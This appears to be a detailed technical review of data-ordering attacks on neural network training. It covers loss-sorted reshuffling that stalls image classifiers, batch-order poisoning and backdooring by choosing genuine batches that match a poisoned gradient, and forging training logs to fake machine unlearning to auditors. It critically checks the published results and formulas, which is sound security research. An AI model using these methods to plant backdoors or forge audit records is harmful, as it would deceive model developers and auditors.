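| Dataset and model | Batch size | Nη over the range of learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 32–64 | 9.4–190 |
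| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 64 | 0.8–78 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-BiT | 4,096 | 0.004–0.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 256 | 4.7–470 |

Only the model with very large batches stays below 1 throughout. Elsewhere, the terms in η³ and beyond may be larger than the one in η². The Hessian often makes this worse, since its largest eigenvalues tend to grow to about 1/η during training. The second-order formula therefore explains how order can affect a real network, but it can't predict the size of the effect, which has to be measured directly.

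Beneventano drops the assumption that Nη times the Hessian is small but still assumes that Nη times the gradient is small, which becomes more realistic late in training as the gradient shrinks. An epoch in random order then has the effect of sampling with replacement plus an extra step on a regulariser. In flat directions, this step reduces the differences between the gradients of individual examples, but it usually has little effect in sharply curved directions. The result agrees with that of Smith and colleagues when the Hessian is small. The theorem averages over the random choice of batches, so it gives no regulariser for a particular order, although LeDoux cites it as evidence that each permutation has its own.

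### Momentum and Adam

In plain SGD, the order of the data first affects the model in the η² term. With momentum, it already has an effect in the η term, because early gradients have contributed to more updates than later ones.

If the momentum coefficient μ is 0.9 and the velocity starts at zero, the example with two losses ends at −0.25 after training on A and then B, and at −0.62 after training on B and then A. The gap is more than four times as large as before, and the order that had moved θ further now moves it less. By the end of the second step, the first batch's gradient has counted 1.9 times and the second's only once.

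Most of this difference comes from a delay, because the velocity still holds part of the second gradient and applies it in later steps. If all later gradients were zero, the two runs would drift to −3.4 and −2.6, a gap with the original sign and ten times the −0.08 of plain SGD. Beneventano uses the same factor of ten for the effective learning rate, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. When training stops, though, the last few batches have not had their full effect.

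To cover other optimisers, LeDoux replaces −η∇A with the actual move Δθ, so that the gradient of B changes by ∇²BΔθ. Adam's moves also depend on the order because it divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so one large gradient makes the next steps smaller. Even if every batch's gradient stayed constant, the sum of the updates would depend on the order, and later steps don't make up the difference. LeDoux expects Adam to strengthen the effect of any order that keeps pushing some parameters in the same direction, because it gives larger steps to parameters with small but consistent gradients. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends backward error analysis to Adam with batches, but LeDoux leaves the full interaction between Adam and a structured order open.

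The decay rates of Adam's two running averages can strongly affect how it responds to data order. By default, Adam keeps 0.9 of the old gradient average and 0.999 of the old average of squares at each step. For their attack on CIFAR-10, Shumailov and colleagues report 0.99 and 0.9, so the gradient average decays much more slowly than the average of squares. Suppose the gradients have been steady and then almost vanish, as they might partway through an epoch sorted from high loss to low. Fifty batches later, the gradient average has fallen to 61 per cent of its old value, but the square root of the other average has fallen to 7 per cent. Adam's steps are now more than eight times as long as before. Under the default settings, they would have shrunk to about half a per cent of their earlier length. Part of the damage to the CIFAR-10 models may therefore come from these settings. This doesn't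 apply to the CIFAR-100 models, which the researchers trained using SGD with a momentum of 0.3.

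## Sorting data by loss to stop or slow learning

When Shumailov and colleagues regrouped examples by loss, image classifiers stayed close to random guessing for almost all of training. Sorting whole batches did much less damage, and a good part of it probably came from replaying old data rather than from the order.

### The ranking algorithm

The black-box attack code records the data during the first epoch. In each later epoch, it ranks the examples by the surrogate's loss, arranges them in one of four orders and splits them into new batches. For batch reordering, it ranks whole batches instead. The surrogate trains alongside the target, so each ranking roughly follows the target's progress. A white-box attacker can use the target's own losses.

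With eight examples in batches of four, where 1 has the lowest loss and 8 the highest, the four orders are:

| Order | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Low to high | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| High to low | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Oscillating inwards | 1, 8, 2, 7 | 3, 6, 4, 5 |
| Oscillating outwards | 4, 5, 3, 6 | 2, 7, 1, 8 |

Sorting examples from low to high loss produces the same batches as sorting them from high to low, but in the opposite sequence. The same is true of the two oscillating orders. An oscillating order mixes easy and hard examples in a batch, but the hard ones still largely determine the update, because examples that the model already gets right have gradients close to zero.

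Sorting data from low to high loss resembles a curriculum because easy examples come first. The curriculum that Bengio and colleagues defined adds hard examples to the easy ones and finishes on the full range. The attack instead ends every epoch on the hardest examples alone and starts the next with the easiest. Shumailov and colleagues wanted the model to memorise its data and forget any features that would help with new examples.

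### Loss in place of gradient size

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct label's score is p − 1. When p is 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the gradient has size 0.01. When p is 0.5, the loss is 0.69 and the gradient has size 0.5. When p is 0.01, the loss is 4.6 and the gradient has size 0.99. Both fall as p rises, so ranking examples by loss puts them in the same order as ranking them by the size of this gradient.

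The loss tracks the gradient on the network's parameters less closely, because that gradient also depends on how strongly each parameter affects the scores, which varies from example to example. The loss also keeps growing after the gradient on the score levels off. As p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but the gradient on the score only grows from 0.90 to 0.99.

Ranking examples by loss takes much less work than using their gradients. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the separate gradients of 50,000 examples would contain about 550 billion numbers, compared with 50,000 numbers for their losses.

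The examples' losses also have to differ enough for the ranking to be useful. Shumailov and colleagues tried many settings and found that the attacks work well if the surrogate learns, has a high enough learning rate and doesn't converge to a minimum straight away. If the surrogate immediately fit every example, nearly all the losses would be close to zero, and the order would depend on small accidental differences.

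### Why regrouping does more damage

Suppose a model's only parameter, θ, is at its best value, where the eight training examples have gradients of −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. These average zero, so full gradient descent would leave θ unchanged. The average over a random batch of four has a standard deviation of √3, about 1.7. If an attacker sorts the examples by gradient before batching them, the two batches average −4 and 4. Only 2 of the 70 possible batches of four have averages that far from zero.

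An attacker who can only reorder batches cannot change the averages that random grouping produced. If two batches average −1 and 1, sending one before the other achieves little. Larger batches weaken the attack further, because averaging over more random examples shrinks the differences between batches.

However, this example makes the attack look stronger than it is, because sorting by loss isn't the same as sorting by gradient. If the loss is half the square of the gradient, as in the earlier quadratic examples, examples with gradients of −7 and 7 have the same loss. Sorting by loss would put −3, −1, 1 and 3 in one batch and −7, −5, 5 and 7 in the other. Both batches average zero, so the model would stay where it should be. Regrouping by loss does harm only if examples with similar losses also push the model in similar directions.

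In a classifier, shared labels could cause this. If the network is currently biased towards the label "cat", pictures of cats have low losses and end up close together in the ranking. *Game of Threads* showed that a batch with too many examples of one label raises that label's score. Training on a batch full of cats would therefore increase the bias and could keep the cat pictures together in the next ranking. This mechanism is plausible but has not been measured. It fits one of the 2021 results, in which batches that each contained only one class did the most damage in a single-epoch attack.

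### Results on images and text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the attacks on three datasets. For CIFAR-10, the target was ResNet-18, the surrogate was LeNet-5, and training lasted 100 epochs. For CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes, the target was ResNet-50, a deeper network in the same family as ResNet-18, and the surrogate was MobileNet, a compact image classifier. Training lasted 200 epochs.

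The third dataset, AGNews, contains news articles on four topics. The target model averaged numerical representations of an article's words and passed the result through three fully connected layers. The surrogate had one such layer. Training lasted 50 epochs and used SGD without momentum.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, taken from the epoch with the lowest test loss. The CIFAR-10 results are for batches of 32.

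| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.51 | 75.56 | 90.87 |
| Reordering, low to high | 79.07 | 54.04 | 90.35 |
| Reordering, high to low | 79.65 | 51.48 | 91.80 |
| Reordering, oscillating inwards | 78.18 | 51.78 | 91.10 |
| Reordering, oscillating outwards | 78.65 | 53.05 | 90.92 |
| Reshuffling, low to high | 30.09 | 20.48 | 59.28 |
| Reshuffling, high to low | 31.04 | 21.15 | 56.54 |
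| Reshuffling, oscillating inwards | 28.94 | 31.38 | 89.23 |
| Reshuffling, oscillating outwards | 26.13 | 18.00 | 65.85 |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, 1 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 25 per cent on AGNews.

The table understates how much reshuffling harmed the image models. These models all did best in the first epoch, before the attack began, and performed about as well as random guessing in almost all later epochs. The 26 to 31 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from one epoch of ordinary training.

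For the same reason, the four orders can't explain the differences between the reshuffling results on images. After one normal epoch, the CIFAR-100 models ranged from 18 to 31 per cent accuracy, so chance made a 13-point difference. Variation this early in training is a poor guide to variation among fully trained models, but Shumailov and colleagues ran each attack only once, so they couldn't directly measure the effect of chance at any stage.

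According to the caption of the published results, the best epoch was also the first for AGNews. This is hard to believe, because four copies of a simple text model would be unlikely to range from 57 to 89 per cent in test accuracy after the same normal epoch, and the paper lists training accuracies of 94 to 99 per cent for them. The CIFAR-100 models have the same problem. Their training accuracies are at least 96 per cent, which a ResNet-50 wouldn't reach in one pass, so the training and test figures probably come from different epochs.

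If the training figures come from sorted epochs, they may not even show that the models memorised the data. Training software often calculates accuracy on each batch as it arrives. When many batches in a row contain the same label, a model can get a high score by repeating the label it has just seen.

Batch reordering lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by 22 to 24 on CIFAR-100. On AGNews, it changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. Shumailov and colleagues describe the damage from reordering as zero to 15 per cent, although their CIFAR-100 results are well above that range.

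### Replaying the first epoch

The four ways of reordering batches gave similar accuracies, within 1.5 points of one another on CIFAR-10 and within 2.6 on CIFAR-100, even though one order is the exact reverse of another. This suggests that something common to all four caused most of the drop in accuracy.

All four attacks replay the batches recorded in the first epoch. Normal training shuffles the examples into new batches every epoch and makes small random changes to each image, such as cropping or rotating it. These changes, called augmentation, make the images harder for the network to memorise. Replaying the recorded batches keeps both the groups and the augmented images fixed, so the network trains on exactly the same images in every epoch.

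The training accuracies on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. The unattacked model reached 95.5 per cent, while the models with reordered batches reached 99.4 to 99.6 per cent but did worse on new images, as a network would if it had memorised a fixed set of pictures.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* provides stronger evidence in an extended set of experiments, where the attacker used newly sampled data with new augmentations in each epoch instead of the recording. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, reordering lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. A difference that small in a single run could easily be chance. The AGNews results also fit this explanation, since simple text models usually train without augmentation.

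The main results compare the attacks with an unattacked model, whose lower training accuracy suggests that it received new augmentations each time. If so, the comparison mixes the effect of batch order with the effect of reusing the same augmented data. A fairer baseline would train on the recorded batches in a new random order each epoch. An attacker who controls the data supply can still do harm by replaying old batches, but replaying them in random order might do nearly as much.

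### The part played by batch normalisation

Standard ResNets contain batch normalisation layers, which could make them especially sensitive to how examples are grouped into batches. Such a layer takes each unit's output, subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. The result for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch. For example, an output of 1 becomes −1 in a batch with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, but +1 in a batch with mean −1 and the same standard deviation.

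Sorted batches can make this much worse. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for every cat and 0 for everything else. In a batch of only cats, the mean is 5, and subtracting it removes the signal that identifies a cat. During testing, batch normalization layers use running averages collected during training. At the end of a sorted epoch, these averages mostly reflect the last few batches, which may be very different from the test set.

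*On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization* (Wu, Yun and Sra, 2023) compares training that keeps one random permutation throughout with training that draws a new one each epoch. With a single permutation, each example is always batched with the same others, so the network fits the data as distorted by batch normalization over those particular batches. Drawing a new permutation each epoch varies the distortions, which can then largely average out.

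The effect was largest in linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar functions between their layers. The experiments used networks of up to three layers, trained on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs. The training loss of the deeper networks diverged when they used batch normalisation and the same permutation every epoch, and changing the learning rate, momentum or batch size didn't prevent this. The loss didn't diverge with a new permutation each epoch, or with the same permutation and no batch normalisation.

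The effect on a realistic network was milder. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained ResNet-18 for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, the version with a single permutation learned more slowly towards the end but didn't collapse. Their permutation was random, not sorted by loss. The experiment therefore shows that frozen batches can hurt a network with batch normalisation, but it doesn't show how much of the damage reported in 2021 this effect explains.

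The closest test without batch normalisation is in *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence of Sequential Gradient Methods* (2022), which searches for helpful orders. The model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. When each batch contained a single class, kept the same contents throughout and arrived in random order, test accuracy was 73.5 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent for ordinary mixed batches. The learning rate was ten times lower for the single-class batches, so the grouping may not account for the whole gap.

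The researchers also tried a greedy order. At each step, it picks the remaining batch whose gradient brings the running total closest to what the full gradient would have given. With single-class batches, this raised accuracy from 73.5 to 88.4 per cent at the same learning rate. With randomly mixed batches, it made no difference (92.7 per cent either way), which agrees with the small effect of reordering newly sampled batches.

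Single-class batches, even in random order, left this network's accuracy far above the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. The collapse in the 2021 image experiments must therefore involve another factor, such as batch normalisation, the unusual Adam settings on CIFAR-10, or the ranking by loss. Batch normalisation is unlikely to be the only cause, since reshuffling also lowered accuracy on AGNews by 25 to 34 points in three of the four orders, and the model there was an embedding layer followed by fully connected layers, trained with plain SGD.

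No one appears to have repeated the 2021 reshuffling attack on a ResNet without batch normalisation. It would take less compute to keep the attacked model's weights, recalculate the batch normalisation running averages on random batches, and measure test accuracy again. If accuracy recovered, the averages would be the main problem.

### Attacking a single epoch

Shumailov and colleagues also limited the attack to one epoch to see how long the damage would last. They trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, again with LeNet-5 as the surrogate, and ordered the data randomly in every epoch except epoch 10. In that epoch they tried regrouping examples by loss, reordering whole batches from low to high loss, and filling each batch with a single class.

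The single-class batches did the most damage and wiped out much of the model's progress. This attack doesn't need a surrogate model, since the attacker only has to read the labels. Reordering whole batches from low to high loss looks like the mildest attack, but it still left accuracy about 3 points below the baseline at epoch 100.

One epoch of old data gives the model little chance to memorise frozen images, so replay is a less likely explanation for the lasting damage here than in the attacks that continue throughout training. This experiment is probably the paper's best evidence that order itself can have a long-term effect on a network.

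The evidence is still weak. The error bars in the published graph show how much accuracy varied between batches, not between training runs, so they can't be used to judge whether a 3-point gap would appear again. *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence of Sequential Gradient Methods* reports standard errors between 0.07 and 0.54 points over three runs, so 3 points would be a large gap to arise by chance in its setting. But its ResNet-18 had no batch normalisation and was trained with a different optimiser.

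The experiment also does not show whether the model would eventually have caught up. Shumailov and colleagues report that the damage lasts more than 90 epochs, which is as long as training continued after the attack. Under their definitions, this is an availability attack if the model catches up later and an integrity attack if it never does.

### A regression with two parameters

Shumailov and colleagues also included a two-parameter regression, which is far simpler than a neural network. Four data points are enough to show how their order can affect such a model.

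Suppose we fit the line y = a + bx to the points (−1, −2), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2), and the loss on each point is half the squared error. The best line has a = 0 and b = 1. Training starts from a = b = 0, so the two middle points lie on the line and have zero loss, while the outer two each have a loss of 2. Sorting by loss in batches of two therefore puts the middle points in one batch and the outer points in the other. The middle batch pulls the slope towards 0 and the outer batch pulls it towards 2, but neither changes a.

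When the data is sorted from high to low loss, each epoch starts with the outer batch and ends with the middle batch. With a learning rate of 0.1, the slope settles at 0.947 instead of 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, it settles at 0.995. More training doesn't remove the error this order causes, but a smaller learning rate makes it negligible.

Sorting from low to high loss does even less harm here. At first, the outer batch comes last and pushes the slope up. Once the slope passes 1, the outer points have the lower loss, so the ranking flips and the next epoch pushes the slope back. The slope ends up within 0.01 of the right value. Recalculating the ranking each epoch can therefore work against the attacker, although a large network may not correct itself as well.

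### Switching off ReLU units

Independent evidence on loss-based ordering attacks is scarce, and no other team appears to have published a replication of the 2021 accuracy results. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyzes hostile reshuffling theoretically and cites the 2021 experiments as empirical support, but doesn't repeat them. The ReLU attack that Li and colleagues described in September 2026 opens training with up to 100 examples, each chosen to make the sum of the weights in one layer as low as possible, rather than sorting by loss.

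A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant. When this total is negative, the unit's output stays at zero, so no gradient reaches its weights. If the total is negative for every training example, the unit can recover only if earlier layers change its inputs.

Lower weights make a unit's total more likely to be negative if its inputs are positive, as they usually are after an earlier ReLU layer. But the sum of a whole layer's weights is a crude target, because it can fall when a few weights become very negative while most units keep working. Li and colleagues measured test accuracy, not the number of inactive units, so their results don't show whether the attack works the way they intended.

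They tested openings of four lengths on MNIST, using a fully connected network and Adadelta, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. Test accuracies are in per cent:

| After epoch | Ordinary training | 20 chosen examples | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.96 | 93.02 | 92.73 | 91.95 | 92.06 |
| 2 | 95.45 | 94.77 | 94.20 | 93.77 | 93.82 |
| 3 | 95.35 | 95.31 | 94.85 | 94.59 | 94.42 |
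| 4 | 95.62 | 95.42 | 95.15 | 95.23 | 94.85 |
| 5 | 95.93 | 95.39 | 95.67 | 95.27 | 95.04 |

With 100 chosen examples, the gap narrowed from 1.63 points after the second epoch to 0.89 points at the end of training, or 89 more errors on 10,000 test images. All the attacked models were more accurate after the fifth epoch than after the first, and Li and colleagues describe the effect as modest.

The gap for 20 examples goes from −0.06 to 0.68 points, then to 0.04 and 0.54. Each condition was run only once, all with the same seed, so a difference of half a point could easily be chance. The gap for 100 examples stays between 0.77 and 1.63 points. Repeated runs would help, and a comparison with 100 randomly chosen examples at the start would show whether the greedy choice matters.

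Adding harmful examples worked much better than ordering genuine ones. In the same study, Li and colleagues added 200 synthetic images with a single label to the training set and then shuffled everything. In most cases, accuracy after five epochs was 86 to 88 per cent, about 8 to 10 points below ordinary training.

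## Using clean examples to imitate poisoned ones

An attacker who can't add altered examples to the training set can look for genuine ones that have the same effect. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* introduced two attacks of this kind. Batch-order poisoning makes the model give a chosen label to one particular input, and batch-order backdooring makes it give a chosen label to any input with a trigger. Both work because a training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, so two batches with the same average gradient change the parameters in the same way, however different their examples look.

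### Matching a poisoned gradient

The attacker first builds a poisoned batch P, for example images with a trigger and the label "cat". The model never trains on P. The attacker only calculates the gradient that P would produce at the current parameters, draws batches of genuine examples at random, calculates their gradients too, and sends the model the closest batch S:

minimise ‖∇L(P, θₖ) − ∇L(S, θₖ)‖² over batches S of genuine examples

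Here L(S, θ) is the average loss over the batch S. Training on S changes the parameters θ, so the attacker has to repeat the search for every attack batch.

With the earlier training set of 0, 0, 10 and 10 and the loss ½(θ − x)², a poisoned example with the value 8 would have a gradient of −5 at θ = 3. No genuine example has this gradient, but a batch of four tens and one zero averages 8 and so has the same average gradient. A poisoned value of 15 would have a gradient of −12, which no batch of genuine examples can match because even a ten has a gradient of only −7. Batches of only tens would still move θ in the right direction, but never past 10.

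The matching batch contains four tens, although the training set has only two. This is batch replacement, despite the names of the attacks, because examples may repeat or be left out.

Shumailov and colleagues found that the attack worked best when they filled up to 30 per cent of each attack batch with ordinary examples and chose the rest to match the poison. Choosing more of the batch this way allows a closer match but conflicts more with normal training.

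There are about 10¹¹⁵ ways to pick a batch of 32 images from 50,000, and the attack tries 300 of them at random. Each attack batch therefore takes about 300 extra gradient calculations, so ten attack batches need about as much computation as two normal epochs.

A black-box attacker has to use the surrogate's gradients. In the main backdoor experiment, the target was the image classifier VGG16 and the surrogate was ResNet-18. These networks have different parameters, so the attacker chooses clean images to match the poison's gradients in the surrogate and relies on the same images to imitate the poison in the target.

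### Changing the label of one input

To test the poisoning attack, Shumailov and colleagues trained four image classifiers on clean data for ten epochs and then sent each one 95 attack batches aimed at a single random input. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 assigned the input the attacker's label after three to five batches. MobileNet took ten, and VGG-16 took about 50.

The models lost up to 10 per cent of their accuracy, a large loss for changing one label and one that might well alert the engineers. The experiment used one fixed input, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work on others. Shumailov and colleagues describe their method as a way to control the model's decision when it makes a mistake on data unlike its training set. Changing the label of a picture that the model classifies correctly and confidently may be much harder.

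### Backdoors in an image classifier

The backdoor experiment used CIFAR-10 and two triggers of the same strength, each affecting 30 per cent of the image. One put nine white lines across the top, and the other spread a flag-like pattern over the whole picture. The attacker adds the trigger to training images, calculates their gradient, and then gives the model untriggered images with a similar gradient.

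Trigger accuracy is the share of triggered test images to which the model gives the attacker's label. The table shows it in per cent, with the standard deviation between target labels:

| Training data | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, no attack | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 9.8 ± 1.3 | 10.0 ± 2.3 |
| Images altered with the trigger | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
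| Genuine images, flag-like trigger, white-box | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| Genuine images, flag-like trigger, black-box | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| Genuine images, white lines, white-box | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
| Genuine images, white lines, black-box | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

An unattacked model scores about 10 per cent because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class. The black-box attack with white lines therefore raises the score by only 6 or 7 percentage points.

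The flag-like trigger worked much better, especially for the white-box attacker. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* gives headline figures of 91 per cent for white-box access and 68 per cent for black-box access, but the first is for batches of 32 and the second for batches of 128. With batches of 32, the black-box figure is 56 per cent, so access to the target model added 35 points. It added 28 points with batches of 64 and made almost no difference with batches of 128. Results varied so much between target labels that the black-box attack's higher score at 128 may not be meaningful.

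The backdoor hardly changed the model's accuracy on ordinary images. At a batch size of 32, test accuracy was 79.6 per cent without an attack, 78.5 per cent after the white-box attack and 80.2 per cent after the black-box attack. An engineer who checked only test accuracy would have no reason to suspect an attack.

A trigger can also cause errors without producing the attacker's label. With the black-box flag trigger at a batch size of 32, the model misclassified 78.8 per cent of the triggered images. Since it gave only 56.3 per cent of them the target label, at least 22.5 per cent got some other wrong label. The flag pattern covers much of the picture, so it may cause some of these errors even without the attack. This effect is hard to measure because the paper reports one set of unattacked results for both triggers and doesn't specify which trigger was used.

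### How many batches the backdoor took

The paper gives three different accounts of the attack. According to the main text, the attacker inserted up to 20 attack batches per 50,000 ordinary examples for ten epochs, then inserted 80 more. An appendix gives the last figure as 90. The caption of the results table describes ten normal epochs followed by ten attack batches.

The total is therefore between 10 and 290. Shumailov and colleagues add that most models needed only three to five attack batches to converge. But if the model had already received up to 200 during the first ten epochs, the last few may not have caused the convergence alone.

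All three descriptions put attack batches at the end of training, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would survive further normal training. This matters to an attacker who can't control when training stops. The target models were also early in training, with test accuracy of about 80 per cent. A model that has trained for longer fits most genuine examples well, so their gradients are small, and it may be hard to find a batch that moves the model as far as the poison would.

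### A backdoor in a text classifier

For text, the trigger was a string of 50 commas. The target was a word-averaging model like the earlier AGNews one, but with two further layers instead of three, and the surrogate again had one. Trigger accuracies are again in per cent:

| Batch size | No attack | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16.3 ± 11.2 | 68.8 ± 23.5 | 58.0 ± 19.9 |
| 64 | 11.0 ± 4.6 | 36.4 ± 15.7 | 32.0 ± 16.4 |
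| 128 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 3.2 ± 2.3 |

The attack worked on most triggered texts at a batch size of 32 and almost never at 128. It also hurt normal performance more than the image backdoor did. At a batch size of 32, test accuracy fell from 83.8 per cent to 78.5 per cent with white-box access and to 79.2 per cent with black-box access.

Shumailov and colleagues found that text took more effort, and they suspect this is because the model sums over word representations and some words don't occur in every class. In such a model, a batch changes only the representations of words it contains. To teach the model something about commas, the attacker needs genuine articles with commas, and the commas are only a small part of each article.

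The results without an attack are oddly low on AGNews, the paper's only text dataset. The model has to give every triggered article one of four labels, so if each label had served as the target once, the average would be about 25 per cent. The lower figures suggest that the experiment covered only some of the labels, or left out articles that already had the target label.

### How many batches an exact match needs

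An appendix estimates how many random batches the attacker must try. If a single batch falls within the tolerance with probability q, then n batches all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To limit the risk of failure to p, the attacker needs

n = ln p / ln(1 − q)

The paper assumes that batch gradients are normally distributed, which is reasonable for large random batches. Suppose there is one parameter, the tolerance is a tenth of the standard deviation σ, and the attacker wants a 95 per cent chance of success. If the target gradient is at the mean, the probability q that a random batch's gradient falls within the tolerance is about 0.08, and the attacker needs about 36 batches. If the target is 3σ from the mean, q is about 0.0009 and the attacker needs about 3,330 batches. The paper's simplified version of the formula gives 3,380.

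The version for many parameters has a more serious problem. It replaces ln p with ln(1 − (1 − p)^(1/k)), where k appears to be the number of parameters. For ten independent parameters with every target at the mean, this gives about 64 batches. With that many, each parameter probably has a match in at least one batch, but different parameters may match in different batches. The attacker can send only one batch per step, and it has to match all ten parameters. The chance that a given batch does so is q¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹, so the attacker needs about 2.9 × 10¹¹ batches.

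Even this is generous, because it allows an error of 0.1σ in every parameter. The paper's condition instead limits the total distance, and keeping that below 0.1σ would take more than 10¹⁴ batches. The published formula is therefore not the upper bound on the number of samples that the paper claims it is.

With the 300 candidates used in the experiments, an attacker would match two such parameters about 85 per cent of the time, three about 14 per cent and four about 1 per cent, while VGG16 has more than ten million parameters.

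The formula also requires a non-singular covariance matrix, meaning that the batch gradients vary in every direction. CIFAR-10 can't satisfy this condition for VGG16, because the gradients of its 50,000 training images span at most 50,000 dimensions in a space with millions. Every batch average stays within that subspace, and a poisoned gradient will usually have a component outside it. Sampling more batches can't remove the resulting error.

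Larger batches make an unusual gradient even harder to match. If the batch size goes from 32 to 128, σ halves, so a target that was 3σ away is 6σ away. With the same absolute tolerance, the one-parameter attacker needs about a billion batches instead of 3,330. This may be one reason the white-box flag trigger became less reliable as the batches grew.

### Why a rough match can be enough

A genuine batch can help install a backdoor even if its gradient doesn't exactly match the poisoned one. If t is the poisoned gradient and g is the gradient of the genuine batch, a small step on the genuine batch with learning rate η lowers the loss on the poisoned batch by about η t·g. The attack therefore makes progress whenever t·g is positive, even if g is far from t.

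Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the limits of matching with an example in which genuine gradients always have the form (x, 2x) and the target is (1, 1). No value of x gives an exact match. The closest gradient is (0.6, 1.2), at a distance of 0.45 from the target. But a step on this gradient still lowers the poisoned loss by about 1.8η, which is 90 per cent of the 2η reduction from the exact target.

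In any single direction, the largest of 300 normally distributed draws is on average about 2.9σ above the mean. A search of 300 batches can therefore find one that pushes the model noticeably in the attacker's direction, even though it cannot match millions of parameters.

The squared distance isn't the best measure for this purpose, since

‖t − g‖² = ‖t‖² − 2t·g + ‖g‖²

The last part penalises large gradients. For the target (1, 1), a batch with gradient (3, 3) has exactly the right direction and three times the size, but its squared distance from the target is 8. A batch with zero gradient has a squared distance of only 2, so the search would choose it even though it has no effect. An attacker could instead rank batches by t·g or by the angle between the gradients. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated search might find better batches, so their results may understate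 what gradient matching can do.

However, some of the effect may have little to do with matching. Genuine images chosen to imitate triggered pictures labelled "cat" probably include many cats. As in *Game of Threads*, this surplus would raise the label's score, perhaps enough to decide how the model classifies a strange image with a flag across it. The small change in test accuracy suggests that any general bias was limited. Comparing the attack with batches of randomly chosen cats would help test this, but the published comparisons are only with ordinary data and altered images.

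### Forging a training record

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) soon made a stronger claim in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They argued that if different batches can produce almost the same step, nobody can prove which data trained a model. They credited the data ordering attack as part of their motivation. Shumailov and Papernot worked on both papers.

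Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a model, for instance because a person has withdrawn consent under European privacy law. The safest way is to train again without those examples, but this takes a lot of computation. A company might try to prove that it trained without them by handing over a training log, which records the parameters at each step and the batch used to compute the next ones. A verifier repeats each step and accepts it if the result is within a small distance ε of the recorded parameters.

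A dishonest company can keep the old model and change only the log. For each logged batch that contains the unwanted example, it searches for a replacement batch without the example that gives nearly the same step. This method, called forging, uses the same kind of random search as the backdoor attack, but the search happens after training.

Thudi and colleagues proved that such batches exist if the batches are large enough. The argument starts from two random batches of b examples drawn from the same distribution. The update from each is an average, so it tends to lie close to the mean update:

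probability of being at least ε from the mean ≤ σ²/(bε²)

Here σ² is the variance of a single example's update, summed over all parameters. As b grows, this probability goes to zero, so both batches are almost certainly within ε of the mean and therefore within 2ε of each other.

The bound is of little use for batches of normal size. If σ is 0.01 and ε is 10⁻⁶, b has to exceed 100 million before the right-hand side falls below 1, and MNIST has only 60,000 training images. The proof allows a forger to collect new data and enlarge the batches indefinitely, which companies can't do.

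As batches grow, the updates from clean batches move towards the mean. This helps a forger, who is trying to match the update from a genuine batch, but hinders a poisoner, whose target gradient can stay far from the mean.

Thudi and colleagues tested their search on LeNet-5 and MNIST. For each step that used the unwanted image, they sampled a pool of other images, formed random batches from it, and kept the batch that came closest to the recorded result. The error was generally below 10⁻⁴, and about 10⁻⁶ with batches of 1,000. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they sampled from a fixed set of 1,000 images. Swapping individual images in the best batch improved the match only slightly.

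These errors look tiny partly because they measure the distance between parameters after a step. At the experiment's learning rate of 0.01, a parameter error of 10⁻⁶ means a gradient error of 10⁻⁴. With a small enough learning rate, any batch would produce a tiny error.

Thudi and colleagues concluded that neither a model nor its training log can prove unlearning, and that auditors need to verify the process itself. They acknowledged that some verification schemes might detect their forgeries.

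*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examined how a model's owner might use a forged log to deny that the model trained on a particular example. Membership inference attacks try to detect whether it did. The paper compared the results of these attacks before and after forging, on data that the forgery should not have affected. In one comparison, the results differed for at most 0.3 per cent of the examples in MNIST but 12.4 per cent in CIFAR-10. Two newer attacks gave smaller differences, 0.1 and 6.3 per cent. Ideally the results would not differ at all, so forging looked much less convincing on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset.

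### Forgeries and rounding errors

Whether a forgery passes depends on how much error the verifier accepts. Some error can occur without forgery, because computers round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Training software tests several ways of doing a calculation on the graphics processor (GPU) and picks the fastest, so the order of the additions may change from one run to the next.

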